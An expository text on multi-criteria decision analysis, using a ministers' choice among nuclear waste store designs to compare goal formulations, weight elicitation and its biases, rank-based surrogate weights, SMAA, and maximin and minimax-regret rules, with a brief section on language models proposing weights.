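The same approach can model March's guess about future preferences. Bordley and LiCalzi let the average target drift at random, so the target becomes more uncertain further into the future. Suppose today's safety target follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the mean drifts with a standard deviation of 1 point a year. A store that scores 70 has a 0.84 chance of meeting today's target, and one that scores 50 has a 0.16 chance. For the target in a thousand years, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so the safer store is still better, but by much less.

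The equivalence with expected utility fails if the target depends on the option, as it often does when people see a promising offer and raise their expectations. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) treat standard expected utility as the special case in which the target does not depend on the option. Outside conditions can also affect both the target and the result, as when inflation raises both the return on an investment and the return the investor needs. The investor can then set separate targets for high and low inflation, work out the chance of success under each, and average the two chances, weighted by the probability of each inflation level.

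The target is less clear when nobody will set a pass mark. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it could be the value of walking away from the decision, a threshold the person knows only imperfectly, or what someone in that position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these fully convinces them. They prove that a suitable target can always be invented, but this is no evidence that the ministers have one in mind. The target gives a fuzzy grade such as "0.30 safe" a clear meaning when a regulator or customer will set a standard, but otherwise the grade remains about as obscure as before.

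### Aspiration levels and the distance to them

Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people set a level that would satisfy them and take the first option that reaches it, because comparing every option takes too much effort or is impossible. He called this satisficing. In Wierzbicki's account of Simon, people adjust these aspiration levels with experience, and if a level is out of reach, they get as close to it as they can. Satisficing may also protect against errors in the goal, which is a separate argument for it.

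A common technique called goal programming expresses this mathematically by minimising the distance between the result and the aspiration levels. It can choose badly when the aspirations are modest. Suppose the ministers ask for 60 on safety, 70 on reversibility and 40 on cost saving, and a fifth design, E, has exactly those scores. E's distance is zero, so goal programming chooses it over B, which scores 62, 80 and 45. B is better on every objective and is rejected only because exceeding an aspiration counts as distance.

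Wierzbicki's remedy is to look for results that come "close or better". If the aspirations are out of reach, the method finds an option whose shortfalls are small on all objectives. If there is room to exceed them, it looks for an option that exceeds them all. A common formula for this is

achievement = smallest (score − aspiration) + ε × sum of all (score − aspiration)

where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.01, B's achievement is 2 + 0.17 = 2.17 and E's is 0, so B wins. Suppose the ministers then ask for 60 on everything. No design manages that. C and D both fall short by 10 at worst, but the small second term puts C ahead, by −9.7 to −10.1. Without that term, the formula would be the minimum rule again, with its ties.

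Aspiration levels can also select options that no set of weights would. Design D scores 50, 60 and 60. The average of B and C is 66, 65 and 67.5, which is higher on every objective, so at least one of B and C scores higher than D under any weights. Someone who wants a balanced design might still prefer D, because neither B nor C matches it on all three objectives. Aspiration levels of 50, 60 and 60 would select D.

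Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, concluded that any desired point can replace weights, whether or not it is attainable. But ministers still have to compare the objectives. The formula treats a 10-point shortfall on safety as no worse than a 10-point shortfall on cost saving. Ministers who disagree have to rescale the objectives, and the scaling factors serve much the same purpose as weights.

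The user sets aspiration levels, looks at the best available result, changes the levels and tries again. Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays, in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, built this into a program that could handle up to 99 objectives. They tested it on a forestry industry model with 20 criteria, two for each of ten time periods, and found it very satisfactory, partly because the idea is simple. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988), in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support Part I*, see such programs mainly as a way to learn about an unfamiliar problem, since users do not start with fixed preferences. This fits Slovic's view that people construct their values while answering questions. Because aspiration levels let users learn in this way, they are a good choice for a country's first waste store.

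### Goals in order of priority

Sometimes people can say which goals matter more but cannot put numbers on anything. *Using arguments for making decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2012) handles this with possibilistic logic. Each statement about the world has a level of certainty, and each goal has a level of priority, taken from an ordered scale such as "low", "medium" and "high". The higher the priority of the most important goal an outcome violates, the worse the outcome.

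Suppose the ministers want every objective to reach 60, and give safety high priority, reversibility medium and cost saving low. B violates only the cost goal, so it comes first. A and C both violate the reversibility goal and tie for second. D violates the safety goal and comes last. The tie is hard to accept, because C meets the cost goal and A does not. Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, describes such indecisiveness as common among criteria of this kind and develops finer ones. Considering lower-priority violations too would put C above A.

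When outcomes are uncertain, a decision can be made pessimistically or optimistically. In Amgoud and Prade's example, the sky is cloudy and the walker cares more about staying dry than about having free hands. A pessimist judges an act by its bad outcomes, giving less weight to those that are hardly plausible. The pessimist takes an umbrella because the walker could plausibly get wet without it. An optimist judges an act by its good outcomes, again giving less weight to those that are hardly plausible. The optimist leaves the umbrella at home if free hands matter enough and rain is uncertain enough.

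That comparison requires certainty and priority to share one scale, so that "fairly sure it will rain" can be compared with "fairly keen on free hands". Amgoud and Prade assume that they do. According to one of Weng's axioms, this means that for every certain outcome, there must be a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the person finds equally good. A person who can make such comparisons has already done more than rank goals. In return, the method lets people explain their decisions in ordinary terms. The ministers can tell the public that they rejected D because it fails on safety, without mentioning a weight.

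### When to make a goal precise first

The forms differ mainly in what people have to supply.

| Form | What the decision maker supplies | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | One minimum level for each objective | Legal limits and fixed specifications |
| Fuzzy goal | The start and end of a slope for each objective, with grades that mean the same on all of them | Vague aims where a very poor result on any objective is unacceptable |
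| Uncertain target | Probabilities for the level needed, and which targets must be met together | Standards that a regulator or customer will set later |
| Aspiration levels | One desired level for each objective, revised after each result | Large numbers of options, and users who are still learning what they want |
| Prioritised goals | Yes-or-no goals in order of priority, and rough levels of certainty | Decisions where people can rank but not measure |

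Whichever form they use, the ministers could first spend time making it more precise. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Why It Is Important to Precisiate Goals*, argue that this is often worth the effort, because a small error in the goal can cause a larger loss in the result. Let f be the true value of each option and g an approximation that is never wrong by more than ε. If x is the option with the highest approximate value, then for any other option y

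f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ f(y) − 2ε

The decision maker can therefore lose up to twice the error ε. Suppose ε is 5 and two designs have approximate values of 70 and 69. If the true values are 65 and 74, choosing the first design loses 9 points.

Kosheleva and colleagues also consider someone who wants to be sure not to overlook the true best option. That person must keep every option whose approximate value is within 2ε of the highest. Someone who then treats all the options on this list as equally good could lose as much as 4ε. If ε is 5, for example, an option rated 60 may really be worth 55 while one rated 70 is worth 75. Someone who simply takes the top-rated option can lose at most 2ε.

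Their evidence that companies do better with precise goals is two handbooks on performance indicators. They also estimate the average loss as half the maximum by assuming that every loss between zero and the maximum is equally likely. But in practice, errors that raise or lower every option's score by the same amount do not change the choice.

By the same inequality, an option that leads by more than 2ε is the best despite any errors of up to ε, so more precision is unnecessary. B leads C by only 0.05 on the minimum rule, so it is certain to beat C only if the grades are accurate to within 0.025. Moving the start of the safety slope from 50 to 53 lowers B's grade by almost 0.06. The ministers should therefore discuss that starting point first.

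Making a goal more precise may not be worth the effort. Kosheleva and colleagues recommend optimising the fuzzy goal directly when it is hard to define exactly, as with customer satisfaction or a comfortable drive. There may also be no exact value to discover. If, as Thoma argues, several ways of making a goal exact are equally permissible, the ministers can keep all of them and compare the designs under each, as they can with a set of weights.

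The guarantee also requires the approximation to be nearly right for every option. Leaving out an objective, such as acceptance, can cause a far larger error than any doubt about where a slope begins. Making an aim more precise can introduce an error too. "Retrievable within 50 years for under a billion euros" is easier to compute than "retrievable", but a store that met this criterion would get full marks even if nobody could reopen it after 50 years.

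## Asking about weights, and how far to trust the answers

The ministers agree that safety counts most and cost saving least, but this ranking does not settle which waste store to build. A is best if safety has all the weight, B if safety and reversibility share it equally, and C if all three objectives weigh the same. To choose, the analysts can ask the ministers more about the weights. The hardest questions give exact weights if people can answer them accurately, while easier ones leave a range of possible weights.

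### Ways of asking

*Indifference trade-offs.* The analyst describes two imaginary stores that are equally reversible. One has the best safety and the worst cost. The other has the best cost and a lower level of safety, which the minister adjusts until the two stores seem equally good. Suppose this happens when the second store scores 60 on safety. Then

100 × w(safety) = 60 × w(safety) + 100 × w(cost saving)

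so cost saving weighs 0.4 times as much as safety. If a similar question shows that reversibility weighs 0.6 times as much as safety, the three weights are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for reversibility and 0.2 for cost saving. C is then the best design with 68 points, ahead of B with 64 and A with 59. The difficulty is that people have to fill in a number, and in Slovic's road-safety example this led to very different trade-offs from those implied by people's choices.

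*Swing weighting.* The minister imagines a store at the worst level on every objective and picks the one objective to raise to its best level first. The analyst gives that improvement, or swing, 100 points, and the minister rates the other swings against it. Suppose the ratings are 100 for safety, 60 for reversibility and 40 for cost saving. Dividing each by their total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as before.

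*Intervals.* A minister who cannot give exact ratings may still be sure that the safety swing is worth between 1.5 and 2 times the reversibility swing, and the cost swing between 0.5 and 1 times. C scores highest under every combination of weights in these intervals, so the analyst can stop asking. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes an experiment in which groups expressed their disagreements about a traffic plan as intervals and then narrowed the intervals. The method gave structure to their discussions.

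*Ranking.* The minister only puts the swings in order, which is all the ministers have done so far.

*Comparing whole options.* The minister compares complete designs, and the analyst works back to the weights. Preferring B to A, for example, implies that

40 × w(reversibility) + 35 × w(cost saving) ≥ 28 × w(safety)

Ha and Haddawy (1999), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, point out that most people can say which of two films they preferred, even if they could not say how much they care about the costume designer. Corrente, Greco and Zappalà (2024), in *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression*, build on a method that also records how strong the preferences are. People rank cards representing the options and place blank cards between them, using more blanks for a bigger gap. A computer then looks for weights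 that reproduce the gaps. In an example with four regions and three criteria, weights of 0.47, 0.18 and 0.35 reproduce them almost perfectly.

Comparing whole options helps less with a first waste store than with films, because the ministers have experience of films but not of waste stores. Leaving out an objective can also distort the fitted weights. If a minister prefers C to B because residents would accept C more readily, but the model omits acceptance, the weights will overstate how much that minister cares about safety or cost saving.

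### Why weights depend on the range

Ministers can't say how important cost is until they know the range of possible costs. Suppose they would give up 5 points of safety, on a 100-point scale, to save €1 billion. If costs range from €12 billion down to €4 billion, the largest possible saving is worth 40 points of safety, so cost saving should weigh 0.4 times as much as safety. If costs range only from €6 billion down to €4 billion, the largest saving is worth 10 points and the weight should be 0.1 times that of safety, even though the ministers care about money just as much as before.

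In *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges to test whether people make this adjustment. People changed their weights by less than the theory requires. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is full adjustment, although it also describes the typical adjustment as half of what it should be. A minister who made a third of the required adjustment in the cost example would lower the relative weight from 0.4 to 0.3, which is still three times what it should be.

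How much people account for ranges depends on how the question is asked. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) tested three methods, and Monat lists the results on the same index. Directly rating importance scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62, and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer suggests that people take more account of ranges when a question makes them compare gains on different objectives, which is a good reason to use these questions even though they are harder.

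The error also occurs outside the laboratory. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) mentions a wind-farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point difference in public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment. The stakeholder may have meant this, or may have been comparing acceptance with cost in general.

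Monat thinks people have stable ideas of how important each criterion is, and that analysts should adapt the scales to those ideas. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing between cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the price scale runs only from the lowest of these prices to the highest, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7 points to 3, although it saves only $200 and is worse in every other respect. Monat would instead run the scale from a price the buyer considers terrible to one the buyer considers excellent, which makes the three prices score almost the same.

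Monat tried both approaches with 42 students and university staff. With wide scales and ordinary importance ratings, all of them ranked a Saturn above a Cavalier that cost $100 less but had slightly worse fuel economy and style. With narrow scales and swing weights, six ranked the Cavalier higher. Monat counts those six as mistaken, but some may have preferred to keep the $100. The range still matters with wide scales. The price that participants considered terrible varied from $22,000 to $60,000, so the same weight on price meant different things for different people. The waste analysts fixed their end points in advance, much as Monat recommends, but they still need to state those end points whenever they ask about weights.

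### What happens when an objective is split

Dividing safety into three parts, the health of workers, of the public before the store closes, and of the public afterwards, should not change its total weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this by asking people to weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes in total. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several methods, but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

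Weber and colleagues think that spelling out the parts of an objective makes people notice it more. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests instead that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. If the ministers start from equal weights for three objectives, safety begins with a third of the total. If they split safety into three parts, it begins with three of five equal weights, or three fifths of the total.

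People can make the opposite error when they weight the main objectives first and then divide each weight among its parts. Marttunen and colleagues give an example in which one main objective has two parts, the other has five, and all seven parts are equally important. The second objective should therefore get 2.5 times the weight of the first. If people give the two objectives equal weight, each part of the first gets 0.25 and each part of the second gets 0.10.

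Marttunen and colleagues looked for such errors in 61 environmental and energy decisions. In most of these, people weighted one branch of the hierarchy at a time instead of all the items at once. In 71 percent of 103 sets of weights, the average item had more weight in the smallest branch than in the largest. This fits the predicted error, but some of those people may really have cared more about the items in the small branch. The review also found little sign that people weight the main objectives equally, since the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43.

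Warning people about the splitting error does not reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with students and local residents in a real case about regulating a lake and river. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the error appeared even among people the researchers had told to avoid it.

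*Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averages over many people tend towards equal weights, which can create patterns that no individual shows. Pöyhönen's later experiment confirmed that individuals' weights change when an objective is split into parts, but some people gave the divided objective less weight rather than more. An analyst therefore cannot correct everyone's answers by the same amount. It is better to ask the minister about safety both as a whole and in parts, point out any difference, and ask which answer is right.

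### How much information the numbers contain

Pöyhönen compared five weighting methods and concluded that the numbers people give mainly reflect how they rank the objectives. A person told to start with 10 points for the least important objective might rate four objectives 10, 20, 40 and 70. The same person, told to start with 100 for the most important, might rate them 100, 90, 80 and 70. The order is the same, but the top objective gets a weight of 0.50 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

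Words have the same problem. On one scale, "strongly more important" meant a ratio of 5, and on another it meant 2.33. People chose the phrase about equally often on both, in 22 percent of answers on the first scale and 18 percent on the second. They seem to have responded to its place in the list rather than to the ratio it stood for.

### Weights from a ranking alone

If people can reliably give only an order, an analyst can ask for the order and use a formula to supply the weights. Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron proposed such a method in 1994, using rank-order centroid weights. These are the average of the most extreme weightings that fit the ranking. With three objectives there are three extremes, in the order safety, reversibility, cost saving:

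(1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

Every weighting that fits the ranking is a mixture of these. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, are 20 percent of the first, 20 percent of the second and 60 percent of the third. The possible weights therefore form a triangle with the three extremes as corners, and averaging the corners gives its centre:

- w(safety) = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611
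- w(reversibility) = (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278
- w(cost saving) = (1/3)/3 = 0.111

For n objectives, the weight on the one ranked i-th is (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)/n.

Equal weights are simpler still, since nobody has to be asked about weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that they often predict outcomes nearly as well as weights fitted to data. They work best when options that are good in one respect tend to be good in others, because almost any weights then produce a similar ranking. The waste designs are a harder case, because A is the safest, B the most reversible and C the cheapest.

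The sum reciprocal rule lies between the two. It makes each weight proportional to 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n, which gives the three objectives weights of 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17.

| Design | Centroid weights | Sum reciprocal weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.2 | 60.9 | 46.7 |
| B | 65.1 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| C | 66.7 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| D | 53.9 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

Centroid weights favour A, but only by about half a point, and the other two rules favour C.

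Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that splitting can distort weights based on rankings even if every answer is consistent. Suppose the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the analysts split safety into two parts that deserve 0.26 and 0.24. Reversibility now ranks first, and its centroid weight rises from 0.278 to 0.521. The two safety parts together get only 0.417, so safety weighs less than reversibility, although the ministers think safety matters more. If each design scores the same on both parts of safety, B becomes the best design, with 70.3 points.

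### How often stand-in weights find the best option

Researchers have tested these formulas mostly by simulation. They generate options with random scores, draw a set of "true" weights at random, and find the best option under those weights. They then check whether weights computed only from the ranking of the true ones lead to the same choice. Barron and Barrett compared three formulas that use the ranking in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996). All three did surprisingly well, and centroid weights were the most accurate.

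The result depends on how the researchers draw the true weights. In *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, Danielson and Ekenberg (2017) simulated two million decisions and drew the weights in two ways. The first treats every set of weights that sums to 1 as equally likely, as if people were dividing 100 points among the objectives. The second draws a separate number between 0 and 100 for each objective and then rescales the numbers to sum to 1, as if people were rating the objectives one by one. The table shows how often each rule found the best option.

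| How the true weights were drawn | Objectives and options | Centroid | Sum reciprocal | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a fixed total | 3 and 3 | 90.2% | 89.3% | 72.9% |
| Dividing a fixed total | 12 and 12 | 83.4% | 80.2% | 45.7% |
| Separate ratings | 3 and 3 | 87.3% | 89.1% | 78.3% |
| Separate ratings | 12 and 12 | 73.4% | 81.7% | 58.7% |

Centroid weights have a built-in advantage under the first method. An option's average value over all the possible weights is its score under the average weights. When all weights that fit the ranking are equally likely, their average is the centroid, so no other rule based on the ranking can give a higher average value. The second method produces more even weights, for which the centroid puts too much on the top objective. *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* likewise concludes that how the formulas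 compare in performance depends entirely on how researchers define the set of true weights.

Comparing the formulas with weights that people have actually given avoids this choice. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight formulas with a large sample of weights from real applications. Sum reciprocal weights were the closest on average, and centroid weights did relatively poorly. This evidence favours C over A for the waste store, but it is not decisive, because the people who gave the weights may have made the range and splitting errors. If people adjust too little from equal weights, a formula that matches their answers will have the same bias.

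A high success rate also doesn't measure how much is lost when the method picks the wrong option. If the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ministers who use centroid weights will choose A, which scores 9 points less than C. Asking only for a ranking is also harder to justify when people's numbers contain information beyond the order. In simulations with random errors in the answers, *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* found that numerical ratios did better than rankings under some conditions. A sensible compromise is to start with the ranking and ask for swing ratings if the choice still depends on the weights.

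### Letting a language model answer

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use language models to supply weights. Many use the analytic hierarchy process, in which someone compares objectives in pairs, usually on a scale from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme importance. A computer turns the answers into weights and checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, someone who rates safety three times as important as reversibility, and reversibility twice as important as cost saving, should rate safety about six times as important as cost saving.

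*CritLens* (2026) describes a program that takes a request, such as choosing printers for a remote team, and has a model propose criteria, compare them in pairs and calculate initial weights. The program then repairs inconsistencies and lets the user review the result, partly because the order and length of its input can sway a model used as a judge. In *Doc2AHP* (2026), several model "experts" make the comparisons independently, and a model "leader" adds guidance such as "Safety should be significantly more important than Cost". Doc2AHP turns this guidance into limits on the weights, then finds the weights within those limits that best fit the experts' answers.

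*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a model to weight the criteria for grading other models' answers. The model only picks the more important of two criteria or rates them equal, and a fixed ratio turns each comparison into a number. This avoids relying on numbers from the model that may be meaningful only as a ranking, but the researchers' choice of ratio determines how uneven the weights are.

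Researchers have less evidence on whether such weights match what people want. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) found that one model or several could apply the process to various decision problems, but noted that a lack of standard public datasets limits comparisons with human experts. *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025) tested its weights on 15 decisions, with 20 comparisons for each. In each comparison, a model chose whether the system's weights or a version the researchers had altered by hand better suited the decision. The score was the share of choices that favoured the system's weights, so it measures whether one model judges another model's weights to be plausible, not whether the user would accept them.

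A model can also pass every consistency check with weights that nobody holds. An instruction that safety should matter more than cost doesn't specify the ranges over which the two vary, so a model that follows it can make the same error as people who rate importance directly and ignore those ranges.

A model could still help by putting swing questions to the ministers, restating the ranges each time and pointing out answers that conflict. If it also drafts weights, the ministers should give their own ratings first, because people who adjust too little from equal weights may also adjust too little from a model's suggestion.

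## Choosing when many weightings remain possible

Centroid weights turn the ministers' ranking into a single weighting by averaging all the weightings that fit it. The analysts can instead keep all of those weightings and still rule out some designs, whatever the exact weights are. The ministers then need a decision rule, or another question to answer, only for the designs that remain.

### Which designs drop out

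These are the four designs' scores at the corners of the triangle of possible weights, in the order safety, reversibility, cost saving:

| Design | (1, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 65 | 46.7 |
| B | 62 | 71 | 62.3 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 55 | 56.7 |

B beats D by 12, 16 and 5.7 points at the three corners of the triangle, so it beats D everywhere in the triangle. Every other weighting in the triangle is a mixture of the corners, and B's lead there is the same mixture of its leads at the corners. If the objectives have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, B leads by 9 points. Ha and Haddawy use the same test for a wider class of utility functions. A ranking of n objectives produces only n corners, but other kinds of statement can produce a great many, and finding them all becomes slow.

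No design beats D on every objective. B saves less money than D, C is less reversible, and A is worse in both respects. D can be ruled out only because of what the ministers said about the weights, and only if their list of objectives is complete and the scores are roughly right. In *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012) let each score be a range and check whether one option wins for every value in the ranges and every acceptable utility function. B's smallest lead over D is 5.7 points, so B still beats D under every weighting the ministers' statements allow if no score is wrong by more than 2.8 points.

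The other three designs are potentially optimal, since each is the best at one corner. An option can also be potentially optimal without winning at any corner. Suppose the engineers proposed a design that scored 67 on every objective. It would lose at all three corners, to designs scoring 90, 71 and 70. But with weights of about 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11, A, B and C all score about 66, so the new design would win. To test for this, a computer has to search the inside of the triangle for weights at which the option scores at least as high as every rival.

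### Three rules that pick three designs

The ministers have to choose among A, B and C without knowing more about the weights. Three common rules give three different answers.

| Design | Lowest score | Largest regret | Share of the triangle where it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46.7 | 23.3 | 45% |
| B | 62 | 28 | 21% |
| C | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| D | 50 | 40 | 0% |

*Maximin* picks B, because B never scores below 62. Ministers can apply the rule without a view about which weights are likely, and they can tell people who disagree about the weights that the store scores at least 62 whichever weights they favour. But B's lowest score is only 2 points above C's, while C beats B in 66 percent of the triangle.

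Maximin's choice can also change when all the designs improve equally. Suppose a new retrieval technique adds 10 points to the reversibility of all four. Maximin now picks C, whose lowest score rises from 60 to 65. B's lowest score stays at 62 because it occurs where reversibility has no weight.

*Minimax regret* avoids that problem by looking only at differences. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, define the regret of a decision d under a utility function U as

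regret(d, U) = (highest U of any available option) − U(d)

The largest regret of d is the highest regret it has under any utility function in the feasible set, as if an adversary chose the function after seeing the decision. With weighted scores, the maximum always falls at a corner of the set. C's regrets at the three corners are 20, 11 and 0, so its largest regret is 20, and the other three designs all have a higher one. Hyafil and Boutilier think that choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest is the most natural rule for people who have no probabilities for the utility functions.

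The main objection is that regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a geological survey rules out A, which the ministers were not going to build anyway. The highest scores at the corners are now 70, 71 and 70. B's largest regret falls from 28 to 8 and C's from 20 to 11, so the rule switches from C to B, although nothing about B or C has changed. Someone who wanted B could therefore get it by keeping A off the list. A defender can reply that choosing B meant giving up a much safer store while A was available, and now it doesn't. That reply is fair if the ministers want to limit how far they fall short of what was achievable, but less convincing if they want to know which of B and C is the better store.

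Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, developed stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) for groups. The method works out which weights would make each option the best, instead of asking people for weights. Each option gets an acceptability index, the share of weightings that favour it, and a central weight vector, the average of those weightings. The method suits decisions where nobody will state a preference. *Locating a waste treatment facility by using stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, by Lahdelma, Salminen and Hokkanen, applied it to the choice of a real site near Lappeenranta in Finland, with no information about preferences and only rankings of the sites on each criterion.

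For the three remaining designs, the results are as follows, with weights rounded.

| Design | Best | Best or second best | Average weights where it wins (safety, reversibility, cost saving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 63% | 0.74, 0.21, 0.06 |
| B | 21% | 60% | 0.51, 0.41, 0.08 |
| C | 33% | 77% | 0.50, 0.29, 0.20 |

The last column may be the most useful. A minister who favours A can see that the typical weighting that supports it puts about three quarters of the weight on safety, and consider whether they agree. The middle column follows *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001), which counts every rank instead of only first place. A often ranks first, but it ranks last of the four designs in 10 percent of the triangle, while C seldom ranks low.

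These shares are probabilities only if every point of the triangle is equally likely. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies SMAA to rankings of countries, draws weights uniformly when nothing is known about them. But there is more than one way to draw weights uniformly, as in the simulations of centroid weights. The figures above assume that people divide a fixed total. If people give separate ratings instead, C wins 51 percent of the time, B 28 percent and A 21 percent. This technical choice, which most ministers would never hear about, moves A from first place to last.

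The shares have two other weaknesses. They ignore how much an option wins or loses by, so A's 23-point loss at one corner counts the same as a half-point loss. Similar options also split the share that one of them would get alone. If the engineers offered a second version of A that was slightly better under half the weightings where A now wins, each version would get about 23 percent, and C would lead with 33 percent.

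The shares are therefore better for describing the disagreement than for settling it. Of the other two rules, maximin makes sense when the ministers have promised a minimum standard, and minimax regret when critics will judge them by what they could have built. When the rules disagree, as they do here, another question is usually worth asking before relying on any of them.

### A compromise that no weighting favours

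A, B and C are all potentially optimal, so whichever rule the ministers follow, some weights support the result. In other decisions, a rule can choose an option that no possible weights support. Suppose a decision has two objectives and three options. X scores 100 on the first objective and 0 on the second, Y scores 0 and 100, and Z scores 40 on both. The weight on the first objective is between 0.3 and 0.7.

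Z is worth 40 at every weight. X and Y each range from 30 to 70, and the better of the two is always worth at least 50, so Z is never the best option. But maximin selects Z because its lowest value is 40, against 30 for X and Y, and minimax regret selects Z because its largest regret is 30, against 40 for X and Y.

There is a strong argument that this is a fault. A coin toss between X and Y has an expected score of 50 whatever the weight is, which beats Z by 10 points under every utility function in the set. If the scores really are utilities, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem on sets of utility functions implies that someone with these incomplete preferences prefers the coin toss to Z. Utilities already account for the decision maker's attitude to gambles, so Z's safety is not an extra reason to choose it.

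Z is easier to defend when the weights belong to different people. Suppose one group puts 0.7 on the first objective and another puts 0.3. X is worth 70 to the first group and 30 to the second, and Y is the reverse. Z gives both groups 40. The coin toss gives each group 50 on average, but one group ends up with 30. A government that wants no group to do very badly therefore has a reason to choose Z, though that reason is fairness rather than what either group thinks is best.

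A single person who is drawn to Z may instead be using the wrong formula. Someone who likes balance for its own sake doesn't value options by a weighted sum, and a rule that penalises a very low score on either objective would rank Z first. Aspiration levels led to design D for the same reason. Someone who still accepts the weighted sum after checking it should probably remove every option that is not potentially optimal before applying maximin or minimax regret. That leaves X and Y, which tie, and further questions about the weight can break the tie.

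### Using regret to choose the next question

Even people who doubt regret as a final rule can use it to find which questions are worth asking. The analysts could ask the ministers whether moving safety from its worst level to its best is worth at least as much as moving both reversibility and cost saving from worst to best. A "yes" means that safety has at least half the weight. The line dividing the two answers runs across the triangle from the corner (1/2, 1/2, 0) to the point (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), where A scores 57.5, B 62.25 and C 70.

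| Design | Largest regret before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.3 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| B | 28 | 28 | 7.75 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 11 |

If the answer is "yes", the ministers should choose A and can lose at most 12.5 points. If it is "no", they should choose B, which then dominates A, and can lose at most 7.75 points.

*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes the general procedure. A program finds the option that minimizes the maximum regret, asks a question, uses the answer to narrow the feasible set, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001) choose a question by calculating what the minimax regret would be after each possible answer and weighing the improvement against the burden on the person answering.

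Some questions are much better than others. The analysts could ask whether cost saving deserves at least half the weight of reversibility. If the ministers said yes, C would still be the choice and its largest regret would still be 20, so the question might achieve nothing. It would be better to ask whether they prefer C or A, the design responsible for C's largest regret. The ministers should then choose whichever they prefer, and either answer cuts the largest regret to 7.7, compared with 12.5 after the less helpful answer to the safety question. However, this question is harder to answer well, because the ministers have no experience of whole waste stores.

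The safety question also reveals an oddity in minimax regret. Under this rule, the ministers would choose C before asking, A after a "yes" and B after a "no". They can predict that either answer would make them abandon C, yet they would choose C if they didn't ask. Each choice is reasonable in its own terms, since C hedges against both answers and the hedge is unnecessary once they know which is right. But if the ministers could easily have asked and built C without doing so, they would find that hard to explain. Maximin picks B before the question and after either answer, and the guaranteed score rises by at most a quarter of a point, so an analyst using maximin would see almost no reason to ask.

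If the ministers answer "yes", they can next consider whether the full gain in safety is worth at least twice the other two gains together. A second "yes" leads to A, with a largest regret of 1.7, and a "no" leads to B, with 7.8. If the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the truthful answers are "yes", though only just, and then "no". The ministers therefore build B, which scores 64. That is 4 points less than C, the best design under these weights, but the loss is within the bound of 7.8.

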